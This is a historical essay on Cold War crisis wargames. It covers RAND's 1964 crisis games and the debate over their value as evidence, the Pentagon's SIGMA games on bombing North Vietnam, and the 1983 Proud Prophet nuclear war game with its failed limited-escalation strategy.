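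They concluded that such games are "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena", but still thought them worth playing because other methods also had faults. A historian knows how the crisis ended and tends to make the decisions look tidier than they were, while someone who writes a scenario alone cannot be surprised by it. A game could suggest theories for analysts to check against real crises, as Averch and Lavin did when they checked tit-for-tat against the Cuban missile crisis.

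### Levine's case against games as evidence

Levine, Schelling and Jones argued about this in drafts circulated through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine thought the issues still mattered in 1991, when the exchange was published as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). The term "crisis games" was fairly new in 1964. According to a book extract published by Macmillan, RAND's analysts dropped the word "war" because they had stopped thinking of nuclear war as something to win and had begun to ask how to manage it.

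Levine worried that players who spend days inside one sequence of events come to find it more real than all the sequences they never played, and may then start to treat a plausible story as a probable one. Arithmetic supports him. If a game depends on ten decisions, and the players have an 80 percent chance each time of choosing what real leaders would choose, the chance that all ten choices match is only about 11 percent, even if everyone in the room found each step convincing.

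The natural reply is that a single play can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. If informed people reason their way from small steps to a reckless jump, that is evidence against a theory that rules out such a jump, however unlikely the jump may be. Organisers can also repeat a scenario. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game designed to let analysts record the play, change a key variable and run it again. *Wargames as Data* (2023) explains that more recent designers vary the scenario as an experimental treatment.

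Levine also objected that games rely on "ersatz history", scenarios far removed from present events, and "ersatz people", players who do not share the characteristics of the leaders they represent. He thought the resulting biases made games unfit even for generating hypotheses, which is what Averch and Lavin wanted to use them for. This is a much stronger claim than saying that games prove nothing.

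The RAND games give some support to his point about the players. Most were analysts, not officials, and Averch and Lavin admitted that Red teams usually failed to reproduce the values of Soviet leaders. They wanted Soviet specialists to play Red in future games. Red had such specialists in RAND's political game of April 1956 and avoided open aggression, though that game's scenario was also far less tense.

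But a hypothesis can be true whoever thought of it. RAND analysts playing Soviet leaders came up with tit-for-tat, and Averch and Lavin could still compare it with what Khrushchev had done. Levine's point is stronger as an argument about time. Each of the three games took three or four people two to four weeks to prepare and run, besides the players' time. If most of the resulting ideas reflect the habits of RAND analysts, somebody has to spend more time weeding them out, and might have done better to read about real crises from the start.

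Levine's last objection was that if a game result is worded so that it could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a good chance that people will read it as one. A careful warning in the introduction may not help, because people can repeat the conclusion without the warning.

Averch and Lavin's memorandum is a good example, although they were cautious. Near the end, they tell their Air Force sponsors that the games "consistently suggested" that political leaders would find it extremely important to be able to build up local forces quickly. An officer who wanted more transport aircraft could have quoted that sentence in good faith. But the scenarios put Blue at a local military disadvantage in all three games, so the need for reinforcements was almost an assumption. More specific needs that came up during play, such as improvised air defences and heavy equipment stored near likely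 trouble spots, were less obviously built in, and planners could check them by ordinary analysis without relying on the games.

### What Schelling thought only a game could do

Schelling defended games by defining them narrowly. By his definition, a game needs at least two separate groups making decisions. Neither group can have heard the other's arguments or seen all its information, and neither can have a direct way of knowing everything the other has decided. Many exercises that people call games don't meet this standard, and the North Flank Exercise hardly does, since the two sides kept explaining their plans to each other.

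Schelling insisted on separating the groups because he wanted to study interactions between them, such as bargaining, intimidation and misunderstanding. One person cannot produce a real misunderstanding alone, and neither can a team whose members all know the same things. Schelling compared the problem to a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew it already knows where the face is, so they have to show the picture to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find.

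The diplomatic notes in the RAND games fit this description. A Blue player who wrote a note knew whether it came from weakness or confidence, so he could not judge how it would look to someone who didn't know. Red often read the notes as signs of weakness. An analyst playing both sides alone could have listed that misreading as a possibility, but would have had trouble guessing how easily people would make it.

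Levine's side can fairly reply that the game itself may have caused the misunderstanding. Red had to interpret the notes without an ambassador to consult or any past dealings with these leaders. Schelling was right that separate teams can misread each other in ways that a lone analyst cannot reproduce, but how often they do depends heavily on how the organisers let them communicate.

Schelling made a related argument in his 1987 chapter on war games, which *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes at length. He granted that games motivate people, help them remember maps, and let them try out policies they would not yet seriously propose. He thought ordinary analysis could in principle produce the same insights as games, with one exception that he called an impossibility theorem. A lone analyst, however rigorous or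 imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

That is true almost by definition, and it explains why a free-form game may reveal an option that a formal model lacks. The modeller has to list the possible moves beforehand, while an opponent in another room can make one that isn't on the list. But the theorem does not show that a game is the only remedy, or that it will work. A hostile reviewer or an unfamiliar piece of history can also supply an idea the analyst would never have had, and two teams of RAND colleagues may have the same blind spots.

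The blog post also uses Schelling's remark to defend formal analysis. Even for a simple model of supply and demand, economists have to list the reasons a price might change, some of which may be new to them. So a model can surprise its author too, though only with consequences of what the author put in. If nobody thought to include a third country, calculation can't reveal that it was wavering.

### Jones and the alternatives

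Jones, who had to produce the scenarios, answered the charge of ersatz history. He thought he could construct a perfectly plausible crisis three or four years ahead by starting from current newspapers and adding only future equipment. The Arab–Israeli conflict, for example, had already lasted for years and would probably still be going on in 1970, as would the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. He had only limited confidence in using such scenarios to decide what weapons to buy, but he knew of no other method that gave him even that much, and he could think of worse ones, such as refighting the last war.

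Later events supported his two examples. Israel and its neighbours went to war in 1967 and again in 1973, and Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. But predicting that a quarrel will last is much easier than predicting how it will turn into a crisis, and the players' choices depend mostly on the crisis. RAND's three confrontations between the superpowers in Europe, set in 1966 to 1969, never took place. The Soviet Union did invade Czechoslovakia in August 1968, but Czechoslovakia was its own ally, and NATO did not fight.

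Jones's comparison with other methods is a reasonable defence for a planner who has to buy equipment years ahead and needs some picture of the future. It is much less useful for judging whether Red would have matched every step, because even the best available method may be unable to answer that question. Levine could therefore accept everything Jones said about newspapers and still object to the sentence about reinforcements.

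## The SIGMA games and the theory of graduated pressure, 1962–1967

The Pentagon's games about Vietnam offer a better test than RAND's three crisis games, because the European crises in RAND's games never happened. In 1964, American officials tested in a game a plan to bomb North Vietnam until its leaders gave up the war in the South, and in 1965 the United States carried out much the same plan. Neither side used nuclear weapons in that war, but the theory behind the bombing came largely from thinking about nuclear crises.

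The Joint War Games Agency ran the SIGMA games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. It ran ten between 1962 and 1967, according to the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024). Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that each game took nearly 1,000 hours of work to design and run. The 1962 game began in Laos and spread to Vietnam. The Red team said afterwards that it had meant to win even if that took years, while the Blue team seemed to want only to avoid losing.

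### From nuclear threats to a bombing plan

In February 1964 Walt Rostow, then head of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, proposed using graduated pressure, the step-by-step raising of force, against North Vietnam. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, were gaining ground against a weak government. According to Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Rostow argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnamese industry would make Hanoi's leaders order the Viet Cong to cut back, because Ho Chi Minh "has an industrial complex to protect" and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose.

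Schelling had worked on the same kind of bargaining. He distinguished deterrence from what he later called compellence, which means trying to make an enemy stop or undo something. Compelling is usually harder, because the enemy has to give way in public. It may also take some violence, with a promise to stop if the enemy complies. Mark Moyar, a historian on the Hoover panel, said Schelling influenced the civilians around President Johnson more than any other theorist, and that they believed the Cuban missile crisis had confirmed these ideas. Schelling's own crisis games gave some reason to doubt them, because the teams often misread each other's signals.

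The military chiefs mostly wanted a much heavier attack. According to *Chairmen in Crisis*, the Joint Chiefs' official history (Poole and Andrade, 2013), the service chiefs hoped to change Hanoi's will by destroying its capability to support the insurgents. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman until July 1964, hoped to do so by showing that the United States could destroy that capability. He thought a massive attack was probably unnecessary and would leave nobody in Hanoi willing to cooperate.

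A planner might hold back because a threat to bomb works best while most of the targets are still standing. Suppose, as an invented example, that leaders in Hanoi value continuing the war in the South at 60, giving it up at 0, and their industry at 80. If they expect continuing to cost them all of their industry, they should stop. But if bombers have already destroyed half of it, only 40 is left to threaten, and they should continue.

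If they value their industry at only 20, however, no amount of bombing it will make them stop, whether the bombs fall gradually or all at once. A group of intelligence officers led by Robert Johnson of the State Department examined Rostow's plan and reported in March 1964 that this was roughly Hanoi's position. The group thought Hanoi cared most about controlling all of Vietnam, so it would persevere under bombing and answer American escalation with its own. The group also warned that Washington should decide in advance how far it would go, or it might have no graceful way out. According to Ford, the report had no impact at the time.

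### SIGMA I-64, April 1964

The Joint Chiefs' Joint War Games Agency tested the bombing plan a few weeks later, from 6 to 9 April. Its *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a two-move, free-form game with three teams of about fifteen people each. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China.

Senior officials took an interest in the game. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor*, Bundy (1964) accepted an invitation to take part and assigned one of his White House staff to the Yellow team. But Ford calls it a working-level game, played by officers from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, with more senior people joining the critique on the last day. CIA officers served on several teams. Some of Blue's players firmly believed that air power would win.

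Some of the game's events concerned public opinion. In the game, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in July 1964, addressed the United Nations in fluent English and showed photographs of civilians killed by American bombs. Some of the photographs were fake, but they shocked millions of people.

The game ended without a decision. North Vietnam was still increasing its military pressure on the South despite heavy bombing. Blue was in the position that Robert Johnson's group had warned about. It could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or begin to de-escalate and lose prestige.

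Two CIA officers who had played wrote privately to their director that many participants had made "facile assumptions" about bombing. They thought the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from within South Vietnam and so might go on fighting even if Hanoi told them to stop. Rostow had argued as if the war were a contest between Washington and Hanoi, leaving out the Viet Cong, whom neither fully controlled. The officers also thought the players had seriously underestimated American public opinion.

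The game director wrote in 1964 that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam "can currently deliver by air and commando type raids". This frequently quoted finding covers only South Vietnam's attacks. South Vietnam's air force was tiny compared with America's, so the finding is weak evidence of what American bombers could do. The game's outcome is better evidence, because the bombing in the game included American strikes.

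### SIGMA II-64, September 1964

The agency ran another game on the subject from 8 to 17 September, with only Blue and Red teams and more senior players. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II-64 final report* runs to 199 pages, a far fuller record than exists for Schelling's Berlin games. General Earle Wheeler, who had succeeded Taylor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led Red, the team playing Hanoi, according to Kempster's (1985) newspaper report *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, which was based on Robert Johnson's recollections and declassified papers. John McNaughton of the Pentagon also seems to have played on the Red team.

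By mid-April 1965 in the game, the United States had begun bombing North Vietnam. Blue looked for signs that Hanoi was halting its offensive after the strikes of 2 April and found none. Viet Cong activity increased at once, and the previously quiet communist forces in Laos became active again. Red responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, Blue was still bombing and the situation in South Vietnam was worse than ever.

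Schneider suggested at the Hoover panel that Red's players had drawn on RAND interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which found them highly motivated. The dates make this doubtful, at least for the April game. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in the region, said the researchers briefed officials in Washington only after the United States had bombed North Vietnam in reprisal for the Tonkin Gulf incidents of August. Red's players had a closer source in the intelligence officers around them, who had doubted the bombing plan since March. The games therefore partly repeated an estimate that people taking part already believed.

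### The games beside the war

The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, raised the pressure in steps, and paused several times in the hope of talks. The 1964 games resemble the war that followed in some ways but not in others:

| | In the 1964 games | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on air bases | Red shelled airfields to counter American air power | The Viet Cong shelled Bien Hoa air base in the autumn of 1964 |
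| American marines at Da Nang | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 |
| Sustained bombing | Began in early spring 1965 | Began on 2 March 1965 |
| South Vietnam's General Khanh | Lost power on 1 April 1965 | Lost power in February 1965 |
| Hanoi under bombing | Kept fighting and sent more troops south | Kept fighting and sent more troops south |
| China | Might come to Hanoi's rescue if the bombing expanded | Sent support and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam, but did not fight the American army in the South |
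| Ho Chi Minh at the United Nations | Spoke in New York in July 1964 | Never went |

The matching dates are striking but are little evidence for or against the theory, because a game in which planners act out their own plans is likely to get the timetable about right. Many of Blue's players were helping to plan the real campaign, and everyone knew that President Johnson wanted to put off big decisions until after the November election. In late November General Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, proposed starting the strikes in March or April.

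Hanoi's behaviour matters much more, since Rostow had predicted that bombing would make its leaders call off the insurgents. Red refused in the game, and the real leaders refused from 1965 to 1968. That contradicts the claim that they valued their industry above the war in the South. It does not fully confirm the game's account of why they sent more troops, because the bombing may not have caused that escalation, though it failed to prevent it. Moyar says that North Vietnam sent its first entire division south after the American election, before the sustained bombing began, and had planned to "go for broke" in 1965 anyway.

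The most famous forecast, of 500,000 American troops stuck in Vietnam and mass protests at home, is the hardest to trace. American forces did reach roughly that size by the end of 1967. William Sullivan, a State Department official who played Red in April 1964, remembered a 1963 game that ended in an imaginary 1970 with 500,000 troops in a stalemate and draft riots. But Schneider's team could not find any such game, and a 1966 Joint War Games Agency bulletin lists the 1963 game as cancelled and gives its subject as Indonesia and Malaysia. Other accounts attribute the figure to SIGMA I-64. Sullivan may have confused two games, or later events may have influenced his memory.

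Players did not reliably foresee the protests either. The SIGMA I-64 report said the policy would need strong public and congressional support, but the two CIA officers complained that the players had given too little weight to opinion. In 1966, with the war well under way, Control was still telling the American team that the public might matter more than the team assumed.

### Why the bombing went ahead

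Some powerful participants rejected the games as unrealistic. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, angrily charged in April that the game was rigged. He and others thought the umpires gave air power too little weight. McGeorge Bundy considered the results too pessimistic, and McNamara thought the games emphasized human emotion too much and rational calculations of damage too little. LeMay's complaint had some basis, because Control decided how much the bombing hurt the Viet Cong. McNamara's objection is harder to understand, because graduated pressure was itself a prediction about how frightened people would behave.

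The result was also ambiguous. George Ball, the under secretary of state, took it as an argument against bombing and asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why they were considering air strikes after a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Wheeler, who had resisted the bombing as leader of Red, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In November he argued for a fast, heavy campaign. In poker terms, he said, Hanoi could match a couple of white chips but would probably fold if it had to match a stack of blue ones. General Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff, had argued in September that if moderate pressure failed, it was illogical to expect severe pressure to do anything but increase Hanoi's support for the insurgents.

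The games could not settle this disagreement because they mostly tested graduated pressure. Moyar thinks they would have been much more useful if they had included intensified bombing and an invasion of the North. He cites the heavy bombing of 1972, after which Hanoi signed a peace agreement. The 1972 bombing is weak evidence for what would have worked in 1965, because by 1972 the United States had withdrawn most of its troops and no longer insisted that North Vietnam's army leave the South.

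The doubters also offered no alternative that senior officials would accept. Robert Johnson admitted that his group could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. At the White House on 9 September, while SIGMA II-64 was under way, the president asked whether South Vietnam was worth the effort. Taylor, Wheeler, Rusk and the CIA director, John McCone, all thought it was, and Wheeler said the Joint Chiefs unanimously expected that if the United States lost South Vietnam, it would lose all of Southeast Asia.

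People with that view could believe the games and still choose to bomb. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a president rates losing South Vietnam without a fight at −100, losing it after a war at −130, and saving it through a war at −30. Fighting is then the better choice if the chance of success is above 30 percent, so a game that lowered the president's estimate from 60 to 40 percent would have provided important information without changing the decision.

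Historians disagree about who saw the results and whether they mattered. Robert Johnson believed that the president had probably read them, but Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. H. R. McMaster, a general and historian on the Hoover panel, argued that they could not have mattered much, because the president wanted advice that would let him avoid a controversial choice before the election. Schneider's main hypothesis is that the games kept the Joint Chiefs busy while civilians made the decisions. She bases this partly on a later remark by William Bundy, the State Department official in charge of Asian affairs and McGeorge Bundy's brother, that the planning of spring 1964 had been an "emotional safety valve". Bundy was describing the planning in general, so his remark is only indirect evidence about the games.

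The games did influence some people. McCone recorded that they had reduced his confidence in bombing, and Ball wrote a 67-page critique of the whole policy in October. William Bundy then circulated a 42-page paper that did not attempt to answer all of Ball's arguments, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

SIGMA II-65, held the following summer, came too late to have much influence on policy. It began on 26 July 1965 and had three moves and mostly middle-ranking players, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. The organisers had planned several hours with senior officials at the end but got thirty minutes, and the game director complained about this for three paragraphs. On 28 July, during the game, President Johnson announced that he was sending many more troops.

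### How much credit the games deserve

SIGMA is famous because the Vietnam War went badly. The Joint War Games Agency usually ran three or four senior games a year, or about twenty between 1962 and 1967. If each had a one in ten chance of closely resembling later events by luck, there was about an 88 percent chance that at least one would. Few people now remember the others. One of the agency's 1966 games, for example, assumed that famine had left North Vietnam ready to wind down the war.

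Schneider and Ganz stress that the SIGMA games kept reaching similar conclusions even though the scenarios and players changed. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but the games also shared an organiser, a pool of officials and much of their intelligence. Schneider told the panel that the umpires had "hunched in the correct direction", and that another hundred or two hundred plays might have produced very different outcomes.

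The strongest point in the games' favour is that Red gave a checkable reason for its behaviour, which was that Hanoi wanted the South more than it wanted to keep its factories. Robert Johnson's analysts had said so before anyone played, though, so the game mostly made officials who favoured bombing face an opponent who acted on that preference.

A fairer assessment would count the correct and incorrect predictions in all of the agency's games. Researchers have seldom done this for wargames of the period, although RAND's force-planning game SAFE was checked against history. The Hoover Institution said in 2024 that it would publish some 1,300 wargaming documents over the following year, which should make such a count easier.

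## Proud Prophet, 1983

The SIGMA games let officials try out a bombing plan before they used it. In the summer of 1983, the Pentagon did the same with its plans for a war against the Soviet Union, in a game called Proud Prophet at the National Defense University in Washington. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, secretly made the largest decisions for Blue. When Red's troops were about to break through in northern Germany, he ordered a few small nuclear shells. Within about a week, the two sides had destroyed most of the large cities between London and Warsaw. (Able Archer 83, which people sometimes confuse with this game, was a scripted NATO exercise that November.)

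The university finished an after-action report on the game in 1984, and the Defense Department released part of it in December 2012. The released text covers the game's aims, its organisation and Red's strategic plan, but censors removed most of the material on the course of play and the findings.

Accounts of how the game was played therefore come from other sources. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who watched the game as its official chronicler, described it in his 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age*. Phillip Karber, who ran the office behind the game, discussed it in a 2022 interview. *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning* (Langewiesche, 2024) is a retelling for the New York Times. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, combines all three accounts. Bracken and Karber know far more than outsiders, but they were describing secret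 events about thirty or forty years later, and both had a stake in the game's reputation.

### The doctrines of the early 1980s

NATO's doctrine was flexible response, set out in a 1967 document called MC 14/3. It had three stages. In "direct defence", NATO would try to stop an attack with the kind of weapons the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it would move to "deliberate escalation", raising the violence in steps that could include limited nuclear strikes. The last stage was a "general nuclear response" against Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry.

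The second stage depended on a prediction that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire once they saw NATO use nuclear weapons. A limited strike could bring that about in two ways. Charles Glaser, the main author of a RAND note from the early 1980s, distinguished escalation for direct military benefit from escalation as bargaining, in Schelling's sense. A nuclear shell that destroys a tank column has a direct military benefit, and it also works as bargaining if it persuades the people who sent the tanks that worse will follow. NATO's planners wanted both effects, but a commander who has just lost a tank column may not recognize the strike as an attempt to bargain.

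Soviet forces had grown for two decades, and the Reagan administration had several ideas about how to fight them. One was horizontal escalation, which meant answering an attack in Europe by striking elsewhere, such as at Soviet bases in the Far East. Another was launch on warning, which meant firing land-based missiles when radars and satellites indicated an attack, before incoming warheads could destroy the missiles. Under Pentagon guidance leaked in 1982, American forces were also to prepare to "prevail" in a protracted nuclear war. Other proposals included a single demonstration shot, attacks on the Soviet leadership, an advance into Eastern Europe to win over the Polish and Czech armies, and a second front opened by China.

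Some of these ideas conflicted with each other. A limited strike can force a ceasefire only if somebody in Moscow is alive, in contact with Washington and able to make Soviet commanders obey, but an attack on the leadership removes those people. Launch on warning leaves minutes for a decision, while step-by-step bargaining takes days. Advocates could defend each proposal separately on paper, but players in a game that combined them in one war would have to choose between them.

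### How the Pentagon set up the game

General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1982, and Andrew Marshall, head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, suggested that Weinberger needed a small group to examine the competing strategies. Marshall had helped write the rules for RAND's political game in the 1950s. Weinberger recruited Karber, a defence analyst, to direct the new Strategic Concepts Development Center at the National Defense University and report directly to him and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

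According to War Room, the idea for the game came from Schelling, who had wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise under President Kennedy, but McNamara had opposed it. McNamara presumably objected only to taking part himself, since the Pentagon had paid for Schelling's Berlin games. Schelling met Weinberger and General Jones in November 1981 and told Weinberger that senior officials were quite unprepared for the decisions these strategies would require. They agreed on a game that would test the existing war plans in a simulated crisis, with the secretary and the chairman making the decisions.

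Preparation took a year and a half and included a trial run and a separate game about mobilising industry. Weinberger wanted to hide his part because players might act differently if they knew, and because a leak could alarm the Soviet government at a tense time. Karber therefore stood in for him, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones as chairman. Each morning, Karber went to the Pentagon or called on a secure telephone, described the war to Weinberger and Vessey, and relayed their decisions to the game. Schelling directed Control.

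This arrangement dealt with a problem in many earlier games, where lower-ranking players had to guess what a secretary of defense would do. But Weinberger apparently learned about the war mainly from Karber's summaries, and nobody in the room could watch him decide, so he had less reason than most players to worry about how he looked to colleagues.

According to the after-action report, more than 200 people took part in twelve days of play over seven weeks. The Hoover Institution's archive record lists teams from many of the regional military commands, along with the State Department, the CIA and an officer nominated by each service chief. According to the same record, Karber's centre worked some issues that interested Weinberger into the scenario. Accounts give two starting dates, 2 May and 13 June. Both could be right if the players had a first full day in May and fought most of the war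 in June, when the Hoover record places the game.

Proud Prophet mixed the free-form and rigid methods. According to the after-action report, models calculated the results for ground combat and logistics, and people judged the rest. Blue used NATO's real doctrine and a modified but realistic version of the American plan for nuclear war. Its command team worked through real checklists, so the players could make their own decisions but often chose among options that the war planners had prescribed.

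Weinberger's first nuclear order came when the northern front was about to collapse, and the speed of that collapse presumably depended on the combat model. If the model made Soviet divisions advance too fast, Blue faced the nuclear decision too early. That error would not explain what Red did after the shells landed.

The game's purpose created a second bias, because people who come to test war plans have a reason to carry them out. A Blue team that gave up part of northern Germany on the fifth day would have left most of the plans unused. The organisers' objectives did include finding opportunities to end the war, as well as exploring the risks and benefits of escalating with conventional forces. So a settlement would have been a legitimate result, even if it disappointed some of the planners.

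### Red's plan

The Red team, made up of Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and others, used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Red's strategic plan, the fullest part of the released report, begins with four "laws" of war that the Americans attributed to Soviet theory. Under these laws, a war's outcome depends on the forces each side has at the start, on its wider potential in industry, science and labour, on the political setting, and on the morale of its soldiers and people.

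The plan's first goal was to preserve the rule of the Communist Party, its second was to defend the homeland, and its third was to hold on to the Warsaw Pact countries. Only the fourth goal was to expand, by using any opportunity to shift the balance of power in Red's favour.

Fourteen principles followed. Several called for restraint, such as being patient, accepting compromises as the basis for new demands, and avoiding wars on two fronts. Others were much harsher. Red was to terrorize areas it meant to conquer, so that people would greet the conquest with relief, and to use truces and peace talks to regroup and deceive. It was also to apply economic, cultural and political pressure, partly to stop Western governments from using nuclear weapons.

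Red could have used these instructions to justify stopping after the first nuclear shells. The party's survival ranked above any gain in Germany, and a ceasefire with Soviet troops near Hamburg would have been a good basis for new demands. But the plan also gave Red reasons to continue. If the forces available at the start decide a war, a side that waits while the enemy destroys its missiles and bridges has probably lost. Players who intend to use a truce to regroup also tend to suspect that the enemy wants one for the same reason.

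The plan therefore left Red's players to decide how to answer a limited strike, which makes their answer more interesting than a scripted one. But the part of the record containing their arguments is still secret.

### Eleven shells and what followed

The details in this story all come from Bracken, Karber or Langewiesche, not from the released report. Red mobilised its forces under cover of a large training exercise and secretly used a biological weapon against Bonn, the West German capital. According to War Room, NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. It then moved its forces into defensive positions along the whole West German border.

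When Red and its allies attacked, NATO held in the south and centre but gave ground in the north. Red used chemical weapons on Ramstein and other air bases so that fewer aircraft could attack its tanks. On the fifth simulated day, with Soviet troops near Hamburg, Weinberger authorised eleven nuclear artillery shells, each yielding less than a kiloton. If NATO had really spent four days identifying the attacker, its conventional defence lasted little more than a day, so the game tested direct defence only briefly.

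The shells served their direct military purpose for a while by pausing the Soviet advance. Red answered with nuclear artillery of its own, partly to stop reinforcements from reaching the front. For the first few days, the exchanges stayed close to the front line, and it looked as if restraint might prevail.

The strikes then spread north and south along the line. Both sides began to hit targets in the rear with aircraft and missiles carrying warheads of tens of kilotons. After three days of nuclear war, they had destroyed Bonn, Hamburg, every air base in the region and dozens of bridges over the Oder, the river between East Germany and Poland. By the fifth day, they were using high-yield strategic warheads in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Poland and Kaliningrad, a Soviet territory on the Baltic. By the seventh, they had also carried out dozens of such strikes in France, England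 and eastern Poland.

According to Langewiesche, both sides were still aiming at military targets and had taken care to spare the continental United States and European Russia. Paris, London, Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Brussels were destroyed anyway, along with every major German and Polish city. Carte Blanche had shown the same effect on a smaller scale in 1955. The war in Proud Prophet had also reached Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Hawaii and Alaska by this point, but Blue's horizontal escalation evidently did not relieve the pressure on Europe.

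Blue had now used up the first two stages of NATO's doctrine. War Room reports that Weinberger then ordered the third, the general nuclear response. Bracken puts the toll at half a billion people killed in the exchanges and at least as many later from radiation and starvation. Half a billion was roughly the population of Europe outside the Soviet Union, so the figure makes more sense if it includes a final attack on the two superpowers' own cities. Langewiesche describes an earlier point in the game, the seventh day, when casualties had already passed those of the Second World War.

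The accounts differ over how Red escalated. In the day-by-day story, Red replied in kind and both sides escalated for a week. In Bracken's book, Red saw the limited strikes as an attack on its nation and its honour and answered with an enormous salvo at the United States. War Room includes both versions, describing Red as answering shells with shells and then crediting Karber with the observation that the Soviet side responded with massive retaliation.

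Bracken may have compressed a week of escalation into a paragraph, with the salvo as the last step. But the two versions contradict different beliefs. If Red jumped straight to a massive attack, it saw no escalation ladder at all. If Red matched each step for a week, it could have seen the steps and still found no place to stop, much as the Red teams did in RAND's three crisis games of 1964. The censored pages could show which of these happened.

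### Why the limited strikes did not end the war

In both versions, the prediction behind deliberate escalation failed. Red did not stop when NATO used nuclear weapons, and it did not accept a ceasefire. Ellsberg's formula shows how this could happen even if Red's players were calm and wanted to stop.

After the first shells, Red can strike NATO's rear or hold back. Let N be the value to Red if nuclear use ends there, F the value if Red strikes first at the next level, and S the value if Red holds back and NATO strikes again. As before, Red should hold back only while the chance of another NATO strike is below (N − F)/(N − S). With invented values of −10 for N, −40 for F and −70 for S, the limit is 30/60, or 50 percent. If fresh NATO troops are arriving, so that Red would lose its gains by halting now, N might fall to −25, which would lower the limit to 15/45, or about 33 percent.

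The limited strike was meant to convey that NATO would strike again if Red continued and would not if Red stopped. The shells made the first part of this threat believable. But if Red believes only that part, the shells have raised its estimate of the chance of another NATO strike above the limit, and it does better to strike first. NATO had to communicate the second part separately. In the game, each commander explained over a simulated hotline that the attacks had a limited purpose, but neither side trusted the messages.

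Each reply then made the next one more likely. After Red fired its shells, Blue thought another Red attack was more likely, which gave Blue the same reason to move first. Schelling, who was running Control, had described this reciprocal fear in 1958, and Blue and Red apparently both acted on it.

The after-action report, as quoted by War Room, says that a signal can seem clear to the team that sends it and still confuse the team that receives it, even in a game.

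Anger is another possible explanation. *Nuclear War Games*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about Langewiesche's article, quotes a passage in which the players had "grown genuinely angry" by the seventh day and neither side would consider surrender. The post argues that nuclear strategy assumes rationality, which people in a real war might lose as the players did. If so, a team that started the game caring about Hamburg ended it caring about revenge, and a model that fixes its payoffs at the start would not capture that change in values.

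If mistrust drove the war, better proof that a strike was the last one might have stopped it, such as visibly pulling back the artillery that had fired. If anger drove it, Red might have believed the message and fired anyway. The timing slightly supports mistrust, since restraint seemed possible for the first few days and the anger appears at the end of the account. But people remember anger best at its peak, so the players may have felt it earlier.

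### What one play can say about control

A single play of Proud Prophet cannot show that nuclear escalation "inevitably spirals out of control", which is what the Times's summary of Langewiesche's article says the game reveals. Suppose two governments at nuclear war have a 20 percent chance each day of agreeing to stop. They would still fight through all seven days in about 21 percent of such wars (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The outcome of Proud Prophet would then be an unlucky but quite ordinary result of a doctrine that stopped the war within seven days nearly four times in five.

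The after-action report warns readers against taking firm lessons from the game, but the people who later quoted it were less careful. It was written by people who had just seen the full record and knew how many choices by Control and guesses about Soviet behaviour had gone into the result.

Later games give the pessimists some support, but they don't show that escalation is inevitable. War Room mentions games in 2004 and 2018 that ended in much the same way. Lawyers, Guns & Money describes a more recent American study that ran a game of a war with China fifteen times, and three of the runs ended in general nuclear war. That share is alarming, but it is too small to support the blog post's conclusion that nobody can control escalation by actions on the battlefield once it starts.

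Proud Prophet does contradict the more confident claim that NATO could rely on limited strikes to end a war. Such a plan needs the strikes to work nearly every time, because a failure would be so destructive. Suppose that losing northern Germany is worth −100 to NATO, a ceasefire after a limited strike −20, and a general nuclear war −10,000. The strike is then worth trying only if the chance that it leads to general war is below 80/9,980, or about 0.8 percent. One failure in one attempt doesn't prove that the chance is higher, but nobody had good evidence that it was anywhere near that low.

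### Whether Red resembled Soviet planners

Red's players were also American, so their response is not enough to support War Room's conclusion that the players on the American side had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. It shows that one group of Americans misjudged what another would do while pretending to be Soviet leaders. Finding out whether either group understood Soviet doctrine requires asking people who had served under it.

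Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev is a good witness because he was a senior officer of the Soviet General Staff in 1983 and later headed it. The National Security Archive (2016) published notes of an interview he gave to Don Oberdorfer of the Washington Post in January 1990. Akhromeyev said he had felt no immediate threat of war in 1983. But he had thought the United States was pressing for world supremacy and might start a war with the Soviet Union as a result.

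An officer with those beliefs would have been very suspicious of a hotline message about limited intentions, so Red's mistrust looks realistic. That mistrust probably surprised the Americans more than it should have. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he and many in his administration had assumed the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable. He later realised, as he dealt with Soviet leaders, that many of them were genuinely afraid of one.

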